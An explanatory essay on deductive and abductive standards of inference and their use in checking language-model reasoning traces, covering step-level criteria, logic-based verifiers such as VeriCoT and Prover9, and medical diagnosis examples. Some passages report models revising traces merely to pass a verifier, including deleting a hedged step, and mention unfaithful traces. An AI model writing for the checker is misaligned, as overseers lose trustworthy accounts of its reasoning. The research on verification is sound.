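# Deductive and abductive standards for checking reasoning in medicine, law and science, and their use in verifying language-model outputs

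## Deduction, abduction and what it means to check a step

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually write out some reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they give an answer. A person or a second program can check the trace for mistakes, but needs a standard for telling a good step from a bad one. The strictest standard, which comes from logic, is that a step's conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Mathematicians work to that standard, but physicians, courts and scientists mostly can't, because they start from incomplete evidence and look for the account that would best explain it. That account may turn out wrong even though all the evidence was right. A checker that holds diagnoses to the mathematician's standard will reject nearly all of them, and one that checks only whether the text sounds plausible will accept many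 bad ones.

### Three kinds of inference

In *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce built three arguments from the same three sentences about a bag of beans, changing only which sentence was the conclusion.

| Inference | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans from this bag are white. These beans are from this bag. | These beans are white. |
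| Induction | These beans are from this bag. These beans are white. | All the beans from this bag are white. |
| Hypothesis, later "abduction" | All the beans from this bag are white. These beans are white. | These beans are from this bag. |

In the deduction, the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. Logicians call such an argument valid and say that its premises entail its conclusion. The induction generalises from a handful of beans to the whole bag, but the next handful might contain a black one. In the abduction, someone finds white beans on a table near the bag and supposes that they came out of it. That would explain their colour, but so would a second bag of white beans.

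Induction and abduction are easy to confuse because both go beyond their premises. Igor Douven's *Abduction* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes them by what the reasoner appeals to. If 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, one may infer that Louise speaks both. This inference is inductive because it rests only on a frequency. Abduction may also use frequencies, but it appeals to what the conclusion would explain as well. In his *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), Peirce admitted that while working on induction he had forgotten what was distinctive about abduction.

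### Peirce's schema and the fallacy inside it

Peirce's later formulation of abduction has three lines:

> We observe a surprising fact, C.
> If A were true, we would expect C.
> So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

Without the words "reason to suspect", the abductive argument commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent: if A then C; C; therefore A. The form is invalid because both premises can be true while A is false. Rain wets the lawn, for example, but a wet lawn may be due to a sprinkler. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about the general pattern. Many different causes could produce the same observation, so true premises do not guarantee a true conclusion. The pattern does identify a candidate explanation worth exploring.

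Peirce's weaker conclusion is therefore essential to the schema. A checker that tests whether A *follows* from C is testing an argument that a careful reasoner never made. But a model that writes "therefore the cause must be A" has committed the fallacy, and the checker should flag the step, even though it may differ from the careful version by a single word.

Peirce also claimed that abduction is the only logical operation that introduces a new idea. As Douven recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that the hypothesis A already appears in the schema's second line, so somebody must have thought of it before the inference began. Frankfurt also rejected reading the schema as a way to select which hypotheses deserve testing, since infinitely many hypotheses could account for any given fact. Douven is less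 sure that this second objection works, because a hypothesis may account for a fact in some sense without explaining it satisfactorily, and the satisfactory explanations may be few.

The dispute concerns two tasks, generating hypotheses and selecting among them. According to *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, Peirce described abduction sometimes as forming a hypothesis and sometimes as choosing one. Gilbert Harman's 1965 account of "inference to the best explanation" concerned selection, in which one accepts a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Peter Lipton later combined the two tasks, with generation first and selection second, and Salimi and colleagues adopt his order.

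If a reasoner selects badly among hypotheses, the trace contains a bad sentence that a checker can find. If the reasoner never generates the right hypothesis, a reader who checks the written steps one at a time may find each of them acceptable, because the error is an omission.

It is harder to say whether selection has a standard of its own. According to an entry in *The Commens Encyclopedia* (2000), a reference work on Peirce, he held that abduction has a kind of correctness that reduces to neither deductive validity nor inductive strength. It is doubtful, according to the same entry, that he gave a convincing argument for this. The criteria people use to compare hypotheses need a separate discussion.

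### A patient with a fever

A 25-year-old woman comes to a clinic with a fever, pain in her flank (the side of the back between the ribs and the hip) and painful urination. The physician suspects a kidney infection. This fits Peirce's schema closely, because the three findings are the surprising fact and a kidney infection would make them expected.

A claim about this patient can stand in one of three relations to the evidence:

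- The evidence entails the claim. "She has a fever and pain in her flank" is true in every situation in which the three findings are true.
- The evidence contradicts the claim. "Her temperature is normal" is false in every such situation.
- The claim is consistent with the evidence, but the evidence does not entail it. "She has a kidney infection" is true in some of those situations and false in others.

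The diagnosis, "she has appendicitis", belongs in the third group, along with almost every other claim about her, such as "she owns a bicycle". Logic alone does not rank these claims. They differ in support, the degree to which the evidence makes a claim reasonable to believe without entailing it, and a checker that only sorts claims into three groups does not measure support.

Adding the premise that every woman with these three findings has a kidney infection makes the argument valid, but the premise is false. Changing "every" to "most" may well make the premise true, but the premises then no longer entail the diagnosis. Adding the "every" premise only moves the gap between the findings and the diagnosis from the inference into the premises, where finding it requires a different kind of check.

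Now suppose the laboratory finds no bacteria or white blood cells in her urine, and a scan shows an inflamed appendix lying against the ureter, the tube that runs from the kidney to the bladder. She still has the fever, flank pain and painful urination, so every original premise remains true, but a kidney infection is no longer the reasonable conclusion. Philosophers call an inference defeasible when new information can overturn it in this way. Deduction is not defeasible, because if a set of premises entails a conclusion, it still does when any other premise is added. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and abduction lacks it.

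An abductive step can be judged only against a particular body of evidence. "This is most likely a kidney infection" was reasonable when the patient arrived, but not after a scan pointed to another diagnosis. A checker who has the whole file, including the scan, can easily mark down a step that was right when the reasoner took it.

### Cutting a trace into steps and judging each one

A step-level check tests every step of a trace, not only the final answer. The checker must first decide where each step begins and ends, and models do not divide their text consistently. For *ProcessBench*, a collection of mathematical solutions with the errors marked, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first tried splitting the solutions at blank lines. Some models left a blank line after every fragment and others put several inferences in one long paragraph, so the researchers used a language model to re-divide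 all the solutions into complete logical steps.

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) splits a sentence when its clauses have different functions. In "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check", the first clause draws a conclusion and the second makes a plan. Clinical prose needs to be split in the same way. "The flank pain points to the kidney, which the positive urine culture confirms" contains an inference and a report of a test result, and a single verdict on the sentence would not distinguish them.

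Researchers long used inconsistent criteria to check reasoning steps. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) surveys the field and sorts these criteria into four categories: factuality, validity, coherence and utility.

A step is factual, or grounded in a broad sense, if the facts it states appear in the case material or another reliable source. If the patient's record mentions no earlier infections, "she has had two bladder infections before" is ungrounded. "Kidney infections often cause fever" is not in her record either, but a medical reference would ground it. Lee and Hockenmaier note that fact-checking programs that search for sources handle trivia well but have much more trouble with subtle common-sense knowledge.

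The survey records two definitions of validity, which concerns the inference from earlier steps to a new one. The strict definition requires the earlier steps to entail the new step, while the loose one requires only that the new step not contradict them. The choice matters little in arithmetic, where a sum is either right or wrong, but it changes the result in the patient's case. The strict test rejects the kidney infection, and the loose test accepts it together with the appendicitis and the bicycle. Only the strict definition matches what logicians mean by "valid", and researchers have automated it in several ways, but neither definition measures how strongly the earlier steps support the new one.

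A step is coherent if the earlier steps supply what it relies on. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of "Next, we add 42 to 16" in a trace that never showed where the 42 came from. In the clinic, a step that begins "given the positive culture" is incoherent if no earlier step includes a culture, even when the result is in the file. Coherence is the most subjective of the four criteria. Two teams that annotated the same collection of science explanations disagreed about whether it was a necessary step to state the truism that a part of something is present in that thing.

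Utility is whether a step helps to reach the correct final answer. "She is 25, so she is an adult" is grounded, valid and coherent, but it does not help the physician reach that answer. One way to measure utility is to compare the step with a known solution. Another is to have a model continue from the step many times and count how often it reaches the correct answer. The second method has the advantage of needing only the correct answer, not human labels, but it can give a high score to a false step if the continuations happen to reach that answer anyway.

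Checks designed for medicine adapt these criteria to give more weight to support. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026), annotators read a patient's case and a model's trace split into segments, then judged whether each segment was clinically appropriate, supported by the case and safe to trust. They could mark a segment correct if it was a "clinically reasonable inference", a ground that no entailment test would accept. But they also had to mark down plausible statements that left out an important qualification. This requirement is stricter than the loose definition of validity, which a vague statement always passes if nothing contradicts it.

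### Why a correct answer is not enough

The steps need checking because a right answer doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was right, as Lee and Hockenmaier point out. The best known evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues, who had experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics look for the earliest wrong step in 3,400 solutions by twelve openly available models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on grade-school problems, 18.8% and 32.2% on two harder sets, and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The experts counted missing justifications as errors, along with false statements and bad inferences, so these figures cover more than strictly invalid steps.

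Those models date from 2024, and stronger ones do better. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to very hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with correct answers, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. Most of these errors were harmless because the model corrected them, made them in a side remark or on a path it later abandoned, or gave an answer that did not depend on the exact number. The argument for the answer itself failed in only two cases. In one of them, the question was, in effect, whether clipping a mute to a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model argued that the *amplitude* would fall and answered "down". The frequency does go down, but because the mute adds mass.

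Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in longer traces from three reasoning models. Of the wrong steps, 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, 6.0% fed into a correct answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. Counting wrong steps therefore exaggerates how often the argument itself is unsound. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), however, reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of correct answers in three small models of seven or eight billion parameters, though that figure depends on the passing score chosen.

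Some evidence from medicine supports the other side. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), ten models diagnosed hospital patients and explained their diagnoses. Across 3,033 case-model pairs, the scores for diagnosis and reasoning had a correlation of 0.85. The study treats this as ruling out superficial pattern-matching, which seems too strong. Part of the correlation comes from the scoring, because an explanation had to match an expert panel's reasoning closely to score well, and an explanation of the wrong diagnosis can hardly match the panel's reasoning for the right one.

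Knowing the correct answer can also make a check less reliable. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models check the physics traces with and without the certified answer. With it, the models caught 30 percentage points more of the traces that ended in a wrong answer, but they did no better on traces with a correct answer and a false step. The researchers then told seven of the models that the wrong answer in each wrong-answer trace was the certified one. The models flagged these traces 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, though the reasoning was the same. Much of what looked like checking the argument was comparing answers, which a physician seeing the woman with the fever for the first time cannot do because there is no certified answer yet.

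None of the four criteria covers faithfulness, which is whether a trace reflects the process that produced the model's answer. A trace can pass every test of its steps and still be unfaithful, because the model may have reached its answer in one way and written down sound reasoning of another kind.

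## Checking whether a step strictly follows

Programs have long been able to test whether one formula follows from others, so strict validity is the criterion that a machine can check most exactly. But a reasoning trace is in English, so a checker must first translate it into formulas (autoformalization) and add the premises that the writer left unstated. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for both tasks and a conventional logic program for the test itself. The verdicts of its checker, VeriCoT, depend at least as much on the translation and the added premises as on the logic.

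### From an English sentence to a verdict

VeriCoT's formulas are in first-order logic, a formal language with names for individuals, symbols for their properties and relations, and the expressions "for every" and "there is". Feng and colleagues explain the procedure with a simplified tax-benefit case. A document states that a child qualifies for benefits if the child is under 21 and lives with a parent. The question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023, and the model's trace has four steps:

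1. Charlie's year of birth is 2005, and he lives with his parent Bob.
2. Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023.
3. A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies.
4. Therefore Charlie qualifies in 2023.

VeriCoT takes the steps in order and keeps a growing list of established statements, initially empty. For each step, the language model first tries to translate the step into a formula using the symbols from earlier steps. At step 2 it has symbols for people, birth years and living together but none for age, so its first attempt fails. It then declares a new symbol for a person's age in a given year and tries again. If repeated attempts fail, VeriCoT marks the step as untranslatable.

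A solver called Z3 next tests for contradiction by searching for a situation in which the established statements and the new step are all true. If there is none, the step contradicts the established statements. Z3 then tests for entailment by searching for a situation in which the established statements are true and the new step is false. If there is none, the step follows from them.

Step 2 is consistent with the statements on the list but doesn't follow from them. None of them connects a birth year with an age, so Charlie could be 40 without contradicting them. The model then proposes premises from the question, the document or common sense that would make the step follow. Here it proposes "someone's age is at most the current year minus their birth year", or age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x) for every person x and year y. Z3 confirms that the premise is consistent with the established statements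 and runs the entailment test again. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, step 2 now follows. Step 3 needs the rule in the document, which covers more cases than the step and so entails it. Step 4 follows from the statements already on the list. If the model had found no premise that made a step follow, VeriCoT would have reported the step as "ungrounded", which here means only that the tool could not make it follow.

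In an optional final stage, a language model judges the added premises, because Z3 accepts any premise that is consistent with the rest, even "the sky is purple". The judge checks whether each premise attributed to the document is actually there and whether each common-sense premise is acceptable. Depending on the test set, it accepted 87.3% to 96.4% of the attributed premises and 83.9% to 93.0% of the common-sense ones.

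Feng and colleagues add that if step 2 had put Charlie at "at most 15", the premise about ages would have contradicted it. But the premise as they wrote it sets only an upper limit, so Z3 could satisfy both statements by making Charlie 12, and the step would be labelled ungrounded. To produce a contradiction, the model would also have had to supply a lower limit, such as that a person born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023. The trace fails either way, but the reason given depends on which premises the model wrote down.

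The same thing happened in one of the real test cases, a puzzle about animals. The trace contained the claims that the mouse eats the tiger and that no other eating relationships exist. The second claim is false because the puzzle also contains the sentence "The rabbit eats the dog". VeriCoT reported this claim as ungrounded rather than contradictory because the model had not extracted the sentence about the rabbit as a premise.

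### What a pass is worth

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on three sets of questions. A trace passes only if every step passes. ProofWriter contains artificial puzzles, like the one about the mouse, and each puzzle states the facts and rules needed to solve it. BioASQ contains biomedical questions and supplies research abstracts. SARA contains questions about how US tax law applies to short invented cases, which is a more clear-cut task than applying a legal rule in court.

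| Test set | Traces that passed, no premises added | Traces that passed, premises added | Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of answers that passed | Accuracy of answers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 3.3% | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 2.9% | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 0.6% | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |

The last column follows arithmetically from the three before it, and refers to the version that adds premises.

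With premise generation switched off, only about 13 of 400 traces passed on ProofWriter, 10 of 340 on BioASQ and 2 of 367 on SARA, though at least three quarters of the answers in each set were right. The traces failed mainly because they left out premises that a proof needs, as nearly everyone does when writing. The missing premises included facts stated in the question. VeriCoT starts with an empty list of premises, so it has to add even Charlie's year of birth.

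On ProofWriter, a pass is good evidence that the answer is right, because right answers were about five times as likely to pass as wrong ones. On BioASQ, right answers were only 1.2 times as likely to pass, and the difference between 84.3% and 81.4% is based on about 86 traces that passed, so chance alone could explain it. The 7-point difference on SARA is based on about 56 and could also be chance, though it is more suggestive. For a biomedical question, a pass therefore gives the reader a list of premises to inspect but almost no new reason to trust the answer.

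A failure is even weaker evidence of a wrong answer on the two professional sets, where about four in five of the failed answers were right. Not all of these failures were rejections of good reasoning, since a right answer can rest on a bad step. But the proportion is so close to the overall accuracy that a failure barely changes the odds that the answer is right.

One BioASQ trace suggests why a strict test has trouble with this material. The question was whether connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, could deliver drugs. According to the source material, the pores let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, and the related gap-junction route can deliver large therapeutic molecules. The model added the premise that any such large molecule weighs more than 1,000 daltons, and Z3 found a contradiction. Feng and colleagues regard this as a subtle flaw in the trace, but it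 could equally be an artefact of the translation into logic, since biologists may mean "up to 1,000" as a rough guide and it was translated as an absolute limit.

The researchers also gave the model failed traces, along with the error reports, and asked it to revise the traces. The share that passed rose to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA. Accuracy changed little, falling from 75.8% to 74.1% on ProofWriter and rising by 0.6 points on BioASQ and 1.4 on SARA. The model had mostly learned from the reports how to write traces that pass. In one SARA case about farm labour, VeriCoT could not translate a step stating that there "might be jurisdictional implications", because its formulas could not express possibility. The model deleted the step, and the revised trace passed. The deletion did no harm there, but hedged sentences are often the most important ones in a diagnosis.

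All these figures come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a 2024 model. A current model would probably translate more steps correctly and raise the pass rates. It is less clear whether a pass would become more informative in biomedicine, because translating a rough statement from the literature more accurately does not make it exact.

### When the prover finds no proof

A prover may fail to prove a step because the step is wrong, the translation is wrong, or the writer left something out. VeriCoT marks the whole trace as failed in all three cases. By contrast, *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) never counts a failed proof against the model.

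In their system, a language model breaks its reasoning into separate derivations and lists the premises and earlier derivations that each one rests on. It also gives a verdict on the claim: true, false or uncertain. The system then translates each derivation separately and passes it to a theorem prover, Prover9. It keeps a derivation only if Prover9 can derive the conclusion from the listed supports. A verdict of "true" or "false" stands whatever the prover finds. The system tries to prove the claim, and then its negation, only if the model has answered "uncertain", using the original premises and the derivations it has kept.

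This division of labour suits the models' mistakes. Canoğlu and Qara tested five models, including GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.3, on four sets of logic problems. When a problem had a definite answer, the models seldom gave the opposite one. Much more often they took several sound steps, stopped too early and answered "uncertain". On ProverQA, the hardest set for them, having the prover complete the reasoning raised average accuracy from 65.0% to 78.8%. Across all four sets, the prover changed an "uncertain" to the right answer 326 times and changed a correct "uncertain" to a wrong answer 19 times. When it was also allowed to overrule definite answers, it did so in only 13 of 2,500 cases and introduced more errors than it corrected.

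On the three sets that allow "uncertain" as an answer, Prover9 proved 93% of the derivations. VeriCoT's pass rates are much lower, but they aren't comparable because they are for whole traces, and because Canoğlu and Qara used problems designed for first-order logic. Prover9 failed to prove 2.8% of the steps that applied a single if-then rule, but 21.5% to 28.7% of those that compressed several inferences into one or restated something in other words. A human reader would accept many such steps, so a failed proof of a compressed step is weak evidence of a mistake.

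A user can reasonably trust an answer a little less when one of its steps is unproved, even though the system does not penalise the model for it. On ProofWriter, the models' own verdicts were right 91.3% of the time when the prover had proved every derivation and 65.5% when it had proved only some of them. The gap was smaller on the two harder datasets, at about 8 or 9 points.

A successful proof can also be misleading. If a translation makes the premises contradict one another, any conclusion follows from them, because the premises can never all be true and so can never all be true while the conclusion is false. Contradictory translations, including some that misread an "either … or", caused 41 of the 52 relabellings that ended in a wrong answer. VeriCoT guards against this by discarding any added premise that conflicts with the established statements. Canoğlu and Qara did not test defeasible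 reasoning, which they expect to need its own translator and solver.

### Mathematics, where the premises are settled

Mathematicians can apply the strict standard without these troubles, and machines now apply it to proofs that nobody could check by hand. A mathematician writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language for this purpose, and a small program called the kernel checks that every inference follows from the axioms and earlier results. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. This 1859 conjecture concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the prime numbers are distributed.

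The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Two of the checkers that accepted the proof also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect one, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge called his code "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". A redundant or ugly step is still valid if it follows from the earlier ones.

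Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Everything else is a definition or a consequence of those axioms, so nobody had to ask a language model whether the premises were acceptable. A diagnosis, however, depends on claims about causes and symptoms that may be false.

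Translating a claim into a formal statement remains a problem even in mathematics, though a smaller one. The kernel can establish that the proof proves the formal statement, but not that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. It helped that Loeffler and Stoll had already added a formal version of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, as they describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so Alpöge did not have to write his own. According to unwire.hk, two independent comparison tools then confirmed that he had proved exactly the library's version, not an easier rewording.

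*MENTA v6* (González, 2025), an earlier announcement to Lean users, illustrates the risk. González described his work as a full formalization of an equivalence with the Riemann hypothesis, and wrote that Lean had verified it without "sorry", the keyword that marks a gap in a proof. Within minutes another user, Michael Rothgang, replied by quoting a comment in the code that labelled its zeta function a "stub", meaning a stand-in for something not yet written. Even a correct proof about a stand-in may not establish anything about the real zeta function.

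A certificate also covers only its own statement. In December 2026 OpenAI published six papers presenting counterexamples, found by an internal model, to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that certain four-dimensional spaces must be ordinary spheres. IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证* reports that the accompanying Lean proof is of a single statement, that the conjecture is false, and takes a different route from the papers. It does not cover their further results, such as how the new spaces can be built from simpler pieces. A reader who knew only that the papers came with a Lean proof could easily assume it covered everything in them.

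For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to compare one formal statement and its definitions with what mathematicians mean. VeriCoT needs a faithful translation of every step and every added premise from ordinary language, which can be ambiguous. For example, "up to 1,000" may or may not be a limit.

### The deductivist argument

Deductivism is the view that the strict standard suits all reasoning, not only mathematics. A deductivist regards an argument that seems plausible but not valid as a valid argument with a premise missing. The case for the view goes like this:

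1. People leave out premises that they and their audience take for granted.
2. For any argument, there is some further premise that would make it valid.
3. Anyone who accepts an argument's stated premises and draws its conclusion is committed to such a further premise.
4. So every plausible inference is valid once the reasoner states it in full, and a checker needs to ask only whether the conclusion follows and whether the premises are true.

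VeriCoT's pass rates leave little doubt that people and models omit premises. Adding the premise "if the stated premises are true, then so is the conclusion" makes any argument valid, but it doesn't help a checker. For the woman with the fever, judging whether "if she has these three findings, then she has a kidney infection" is true takes the same work as judging the original inference.

The claim about commitment is where a physician would object, since she would deny that every patient with these findings has a kidney infection. A careful deductivist can offer her something better:

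> The only possible causes of these findings are a kidney infection and a kidney stone.
> She does not have a kidney stone.
> One of the possible causes is present.
> Therefore she has a kidney infection.

This argument is valid, and it resembles how physicians rule out one cause after another. But the scan then points to appendicitis. On the deductivist's account, the argument is still valid, but its list of possible causes was false from the beginning.

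That is a coherent way to describe the mistake, but it doesn't help the physician before the scan, when she needs to know whether her list is complete. A solver can't determine that. Her evidence for the list comes from textbooks and past patients, and it makes the list reasonable to believe without entailing that it is complete. The deductivist may add the premise that the textbooks mention every cause, but she has only the same sort of evidence for that. Sooner or later she has to accept some premise on evidence that could mislead her. Adding premises therefore replaces doubt about the inference with equal doubt about a premise. If she is certain of everything except the list, and gives the list an 80% chance of being complete, the argument guarantees only that its conclusion is at least 80% probable. A trace with many such premises raises the further problem of how to combine the doubts.

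Moving the doubt to the premises can still be useful. A colleague who reads a list of two possible causes can point out that a third is missing, which is harder to do after hearing only "most likely a kidney infection." This is the best reason to use a tool like VeriCoT outside mathematics, but it depends on someone reading the premises, because a verdict of "valid" doesn't show whether the list is complete.

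A more modest deductivist might put the uncertainty into the conclusion. It is reasonable to believe the best available explanation of the evidence, and a kidney infection is the best available explanation of these findings, so it is reasonable to believe that she has a kidney infection. This argument is also valid, and both premises may well have been true when she arrived. The second premise is no longer true after the scan, because a better explanation has become available. This version matches how physicians reason, but the difficulty is now all in deciding that a kidney infection is the best explanation, which an entailment test does not check.

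### Programs that supply the missing premises

*A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, 2026) in effect turns the deductivist's proposal into a program. It defines an abductive problem as one whose premises entail neither the answer nor its negation. Its system, ARGOS, adds common-sense premises until the answer or its negation follows, or until repeated answers from a language model agree closely enough.

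One example comes from a children's reading exercise. The text states that the arctic fox's coat turns white in winter, and the pupil must decide whether this happens "because white absorbs the sun and is warmer". The text does not settle this. In an illustrative run, ARGOS adds the rules that if the fox turns white, it reflects the sun, and that if it reflects the sun, it does not absorb it. It then adds a third rule, that if the fox is white and does not absorb the sun, then white does not absorb the sun. The solver can now deduce that the pupil should answer "false". The answer is sensible, and the argument is valid because the third rule was added as a premise, but that rule generalises from a single animal.

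ARGOS admits a premise if a language model scores it above 0.3 out of 1 for both common sense and relevance. The solver then treats the premise as certain, so one that scored 0.31 counts as much in the proof as a fact stated in the text. The researchers prove that the answer does not depend on which common-sense premises the program adds, assuming only that common sense never conflicts with the premises of the problem.

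In a second paper, *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense*, Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption that everyone shares the same common sense. Suppose a birthday invitation does not mention gifts. One guest believes that people always bring gifts to birthday parties, and another believes that they bring them only on request. The two guests can validly deduce opposite conclusions about whether to bring a gift, and an entailment test would pass both.

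To address this, their new system, PACS, defines the "abductive probability" of an answer as the share of people whose beliefs, together with the stated premises, entail it. It estimates this share by having a language model generate many different sets of beliefs, running the solver on each and taking a majority vote. Agreement is a sensible measure for party etiquette, but whether the woman's appendix is inflamed doesn't depend on how many people hold beliefs that entail a kidney infection.

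### How human explanations fare

If ordinary reasoning falls short of validity only because it leaves out premises, then adding reasonable ones should make most human explanations valid. In *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, Valentino, Pratt-Hartman and Freitas (2021) took 100 examples from each of three datasets that researchers use as models of good explanation. In each example, human annotators had written or assembled an explanation of a correct answer. Valentino and colleagues translated the explanations into logic by hand and checked whether they entailed the answers.

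| Verdict on the explanation | WorldTree (school science) | QASC (school science) | e-SNLI (everyday scenes) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 38.77% | 25.49% | 62.74% | 42.33% |
| Invalid, but a plausible premise would repair it | 38.78% | 21.57% | 17.65% | 26.00% |
| Invalid because of a logical error | 6.12% | 17.65% | 9.80% | 11.19% |
| Invalid, with no discernible argument | 16.33% | 35.29% | 9.80% | 20.47% |

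On average, 57.66% of the explanations were invalid, so a checker that required strict validity would reject more than half of the explanations that researchers treat as correct. Many of the 42.33% that passed merely repeated the conclusion or contained premises that weren't needed to reach it.

One of the repairable explanations concerned bean plants. Pupils had to say which trait is *not* affected by changes in the environment, and the answer was seed type. According to the explanation, seed type is inherited, inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and the environment affects acquired characteristics. To make the answer follow, Valentino and colleagues first had to read the last statement as "affects *only* acquired characteristics". They then had to add that whatever a change in the environment affects, the environment affects, a premise that no teacher would ask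 for but that the proof needs.

Reasonable additions of this kind would repair fewer than half of the invalid explanations, raising the share that are valid from about 42% to 68%. The deductivist's all-purpose premise, "if these statements are true, so is the answer", would repair all of them, even those with plain logical errors. This is a good reason not to let a checker add premises freely.

Missing premises are not always easy to tell apart from errors. Valentino and colleagues list as a logical error an explanation which argues that chordates are vertebrates because both have a closed circulatory system. This argument has the same form as Peirce's abduction about the beans, so a test that grades support might have given it some credit. The two annotators chose the same category in only about 72% of the cases they shared, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the overall pattern.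 The poor result for QASC is also partly due to its design, which limited every explanation to two sentences from a fixed collection.

Valentino and colleagues also checked whether the explanations in the two multiple-choice sets gave a reason to prefer the correct answer over the other options. In 26.53% of the WorldTree examples and 49.02% of the QASC examples, more than one answer was plausible and the explanation gave no reason to choose between them. One QASC question asks what plants require for reproduction. The explanation for the official answer, "animals", is that plants need seed dispersal and animals probably disperse the seeds. It gives no reason to reject sunlight, nutrients or energy, which were also options.

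## Comparing a hypothesis with its rivals

An explanation can make an answer plausible and still give no reason to prefer it to the alternatives, as the one about plants and animals did. An abductive check therefore has to look at the rivals too. It has four steps:

1. List the hypotheses that might explain the evidence.
2. For each hypothesis, work out which findings it explains and which it leaves unexplained.
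3. Compare the hypotheses.
4. Decide whether the leader is good enough to accept, or whether to look for more evidence first.

Suppose the physician who sees the woman with the fever lists three possible causes, the beginning of what doctors call a differential diagnosis.

| Hypothesis | Fever | Flank pain | Painful urination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney infection | Explained | Explained | Explained |
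| Kidney stone | Unexplained | Explained | Sometimes explained |
| Bladder infection | Mostly unexplained | Mostly unexplained | Explained |

A kidney infection is the leading hypothesis because it alone accounts for all three findings, but it is less clear what the physician may conclude from that. *How do Explanations Justify?* (Bodlović and Lewiński, 2024) compares four well-known statements of the inference, which have similar premises but different conclusions. Peirce's conclusion is the weakest, that there is "reason to suspect" the hypothesis is true. Harman concluded that the hypothesis is true, but required the reasoner to be able to reject every rival first. John and Susan Josephson, in a 1994 book on abduction, concluded that it is probably true, and Lipton that it is true or approximately true. The three findings may justify concluding that the patient probably has a kidney infection.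 Under Harman's rule, they don't yet justify concluding that she has one, because the physician has not ruled out a stone.

### What makes one explanation better

According to Harman, quoted in *Inferring and Explaining*, the better hypothesis is simpler and more plausible, explains more, and is less ad hoc, meaning that it needs fewer assumptions made only to rescue it. Salimi and colleagues note in their survey that he declined to define these terms further. For checking a trace, four criteria cover most of what he and later writers had in mind: coverage of the evidence, consistency, simplicity and fit with known mechanisms.

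Coverage is how much of the evidence a hypothesis would lead one to expect. Bodlović and Lewiński discuss a real patient, a 32-year-old woman with dark urine, a high fever and a dry cough, whose blood contained antibodies that attack red blood cells. A respiratory infection alone would explain the fever and cough but not the urine or the antibodies. The diagnosis they consider, haemolytic anaemia (in which the body destroys its own red blood cells) together with a respiratory infection, covers all four findings.

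Consistency, or not contradicting the evidence, is the loose test from the first section, which almost any hypothesis passes.

A simpler hypothesis involves fewer causes or assumptions. One reason to prefer it is that unrelated illnesses seldom occur together. If one woman in 1,000 has the first illness and one in 500 has the second, only one in 500,000 has both. But the anaemia case shows why simplicity can't be the first criterion, since the simpler diagnosis leaves half the findings unexplained. People also tend to give simplicity too much weight. In experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants sometimes grossly overrated the probability of simpler explanations.

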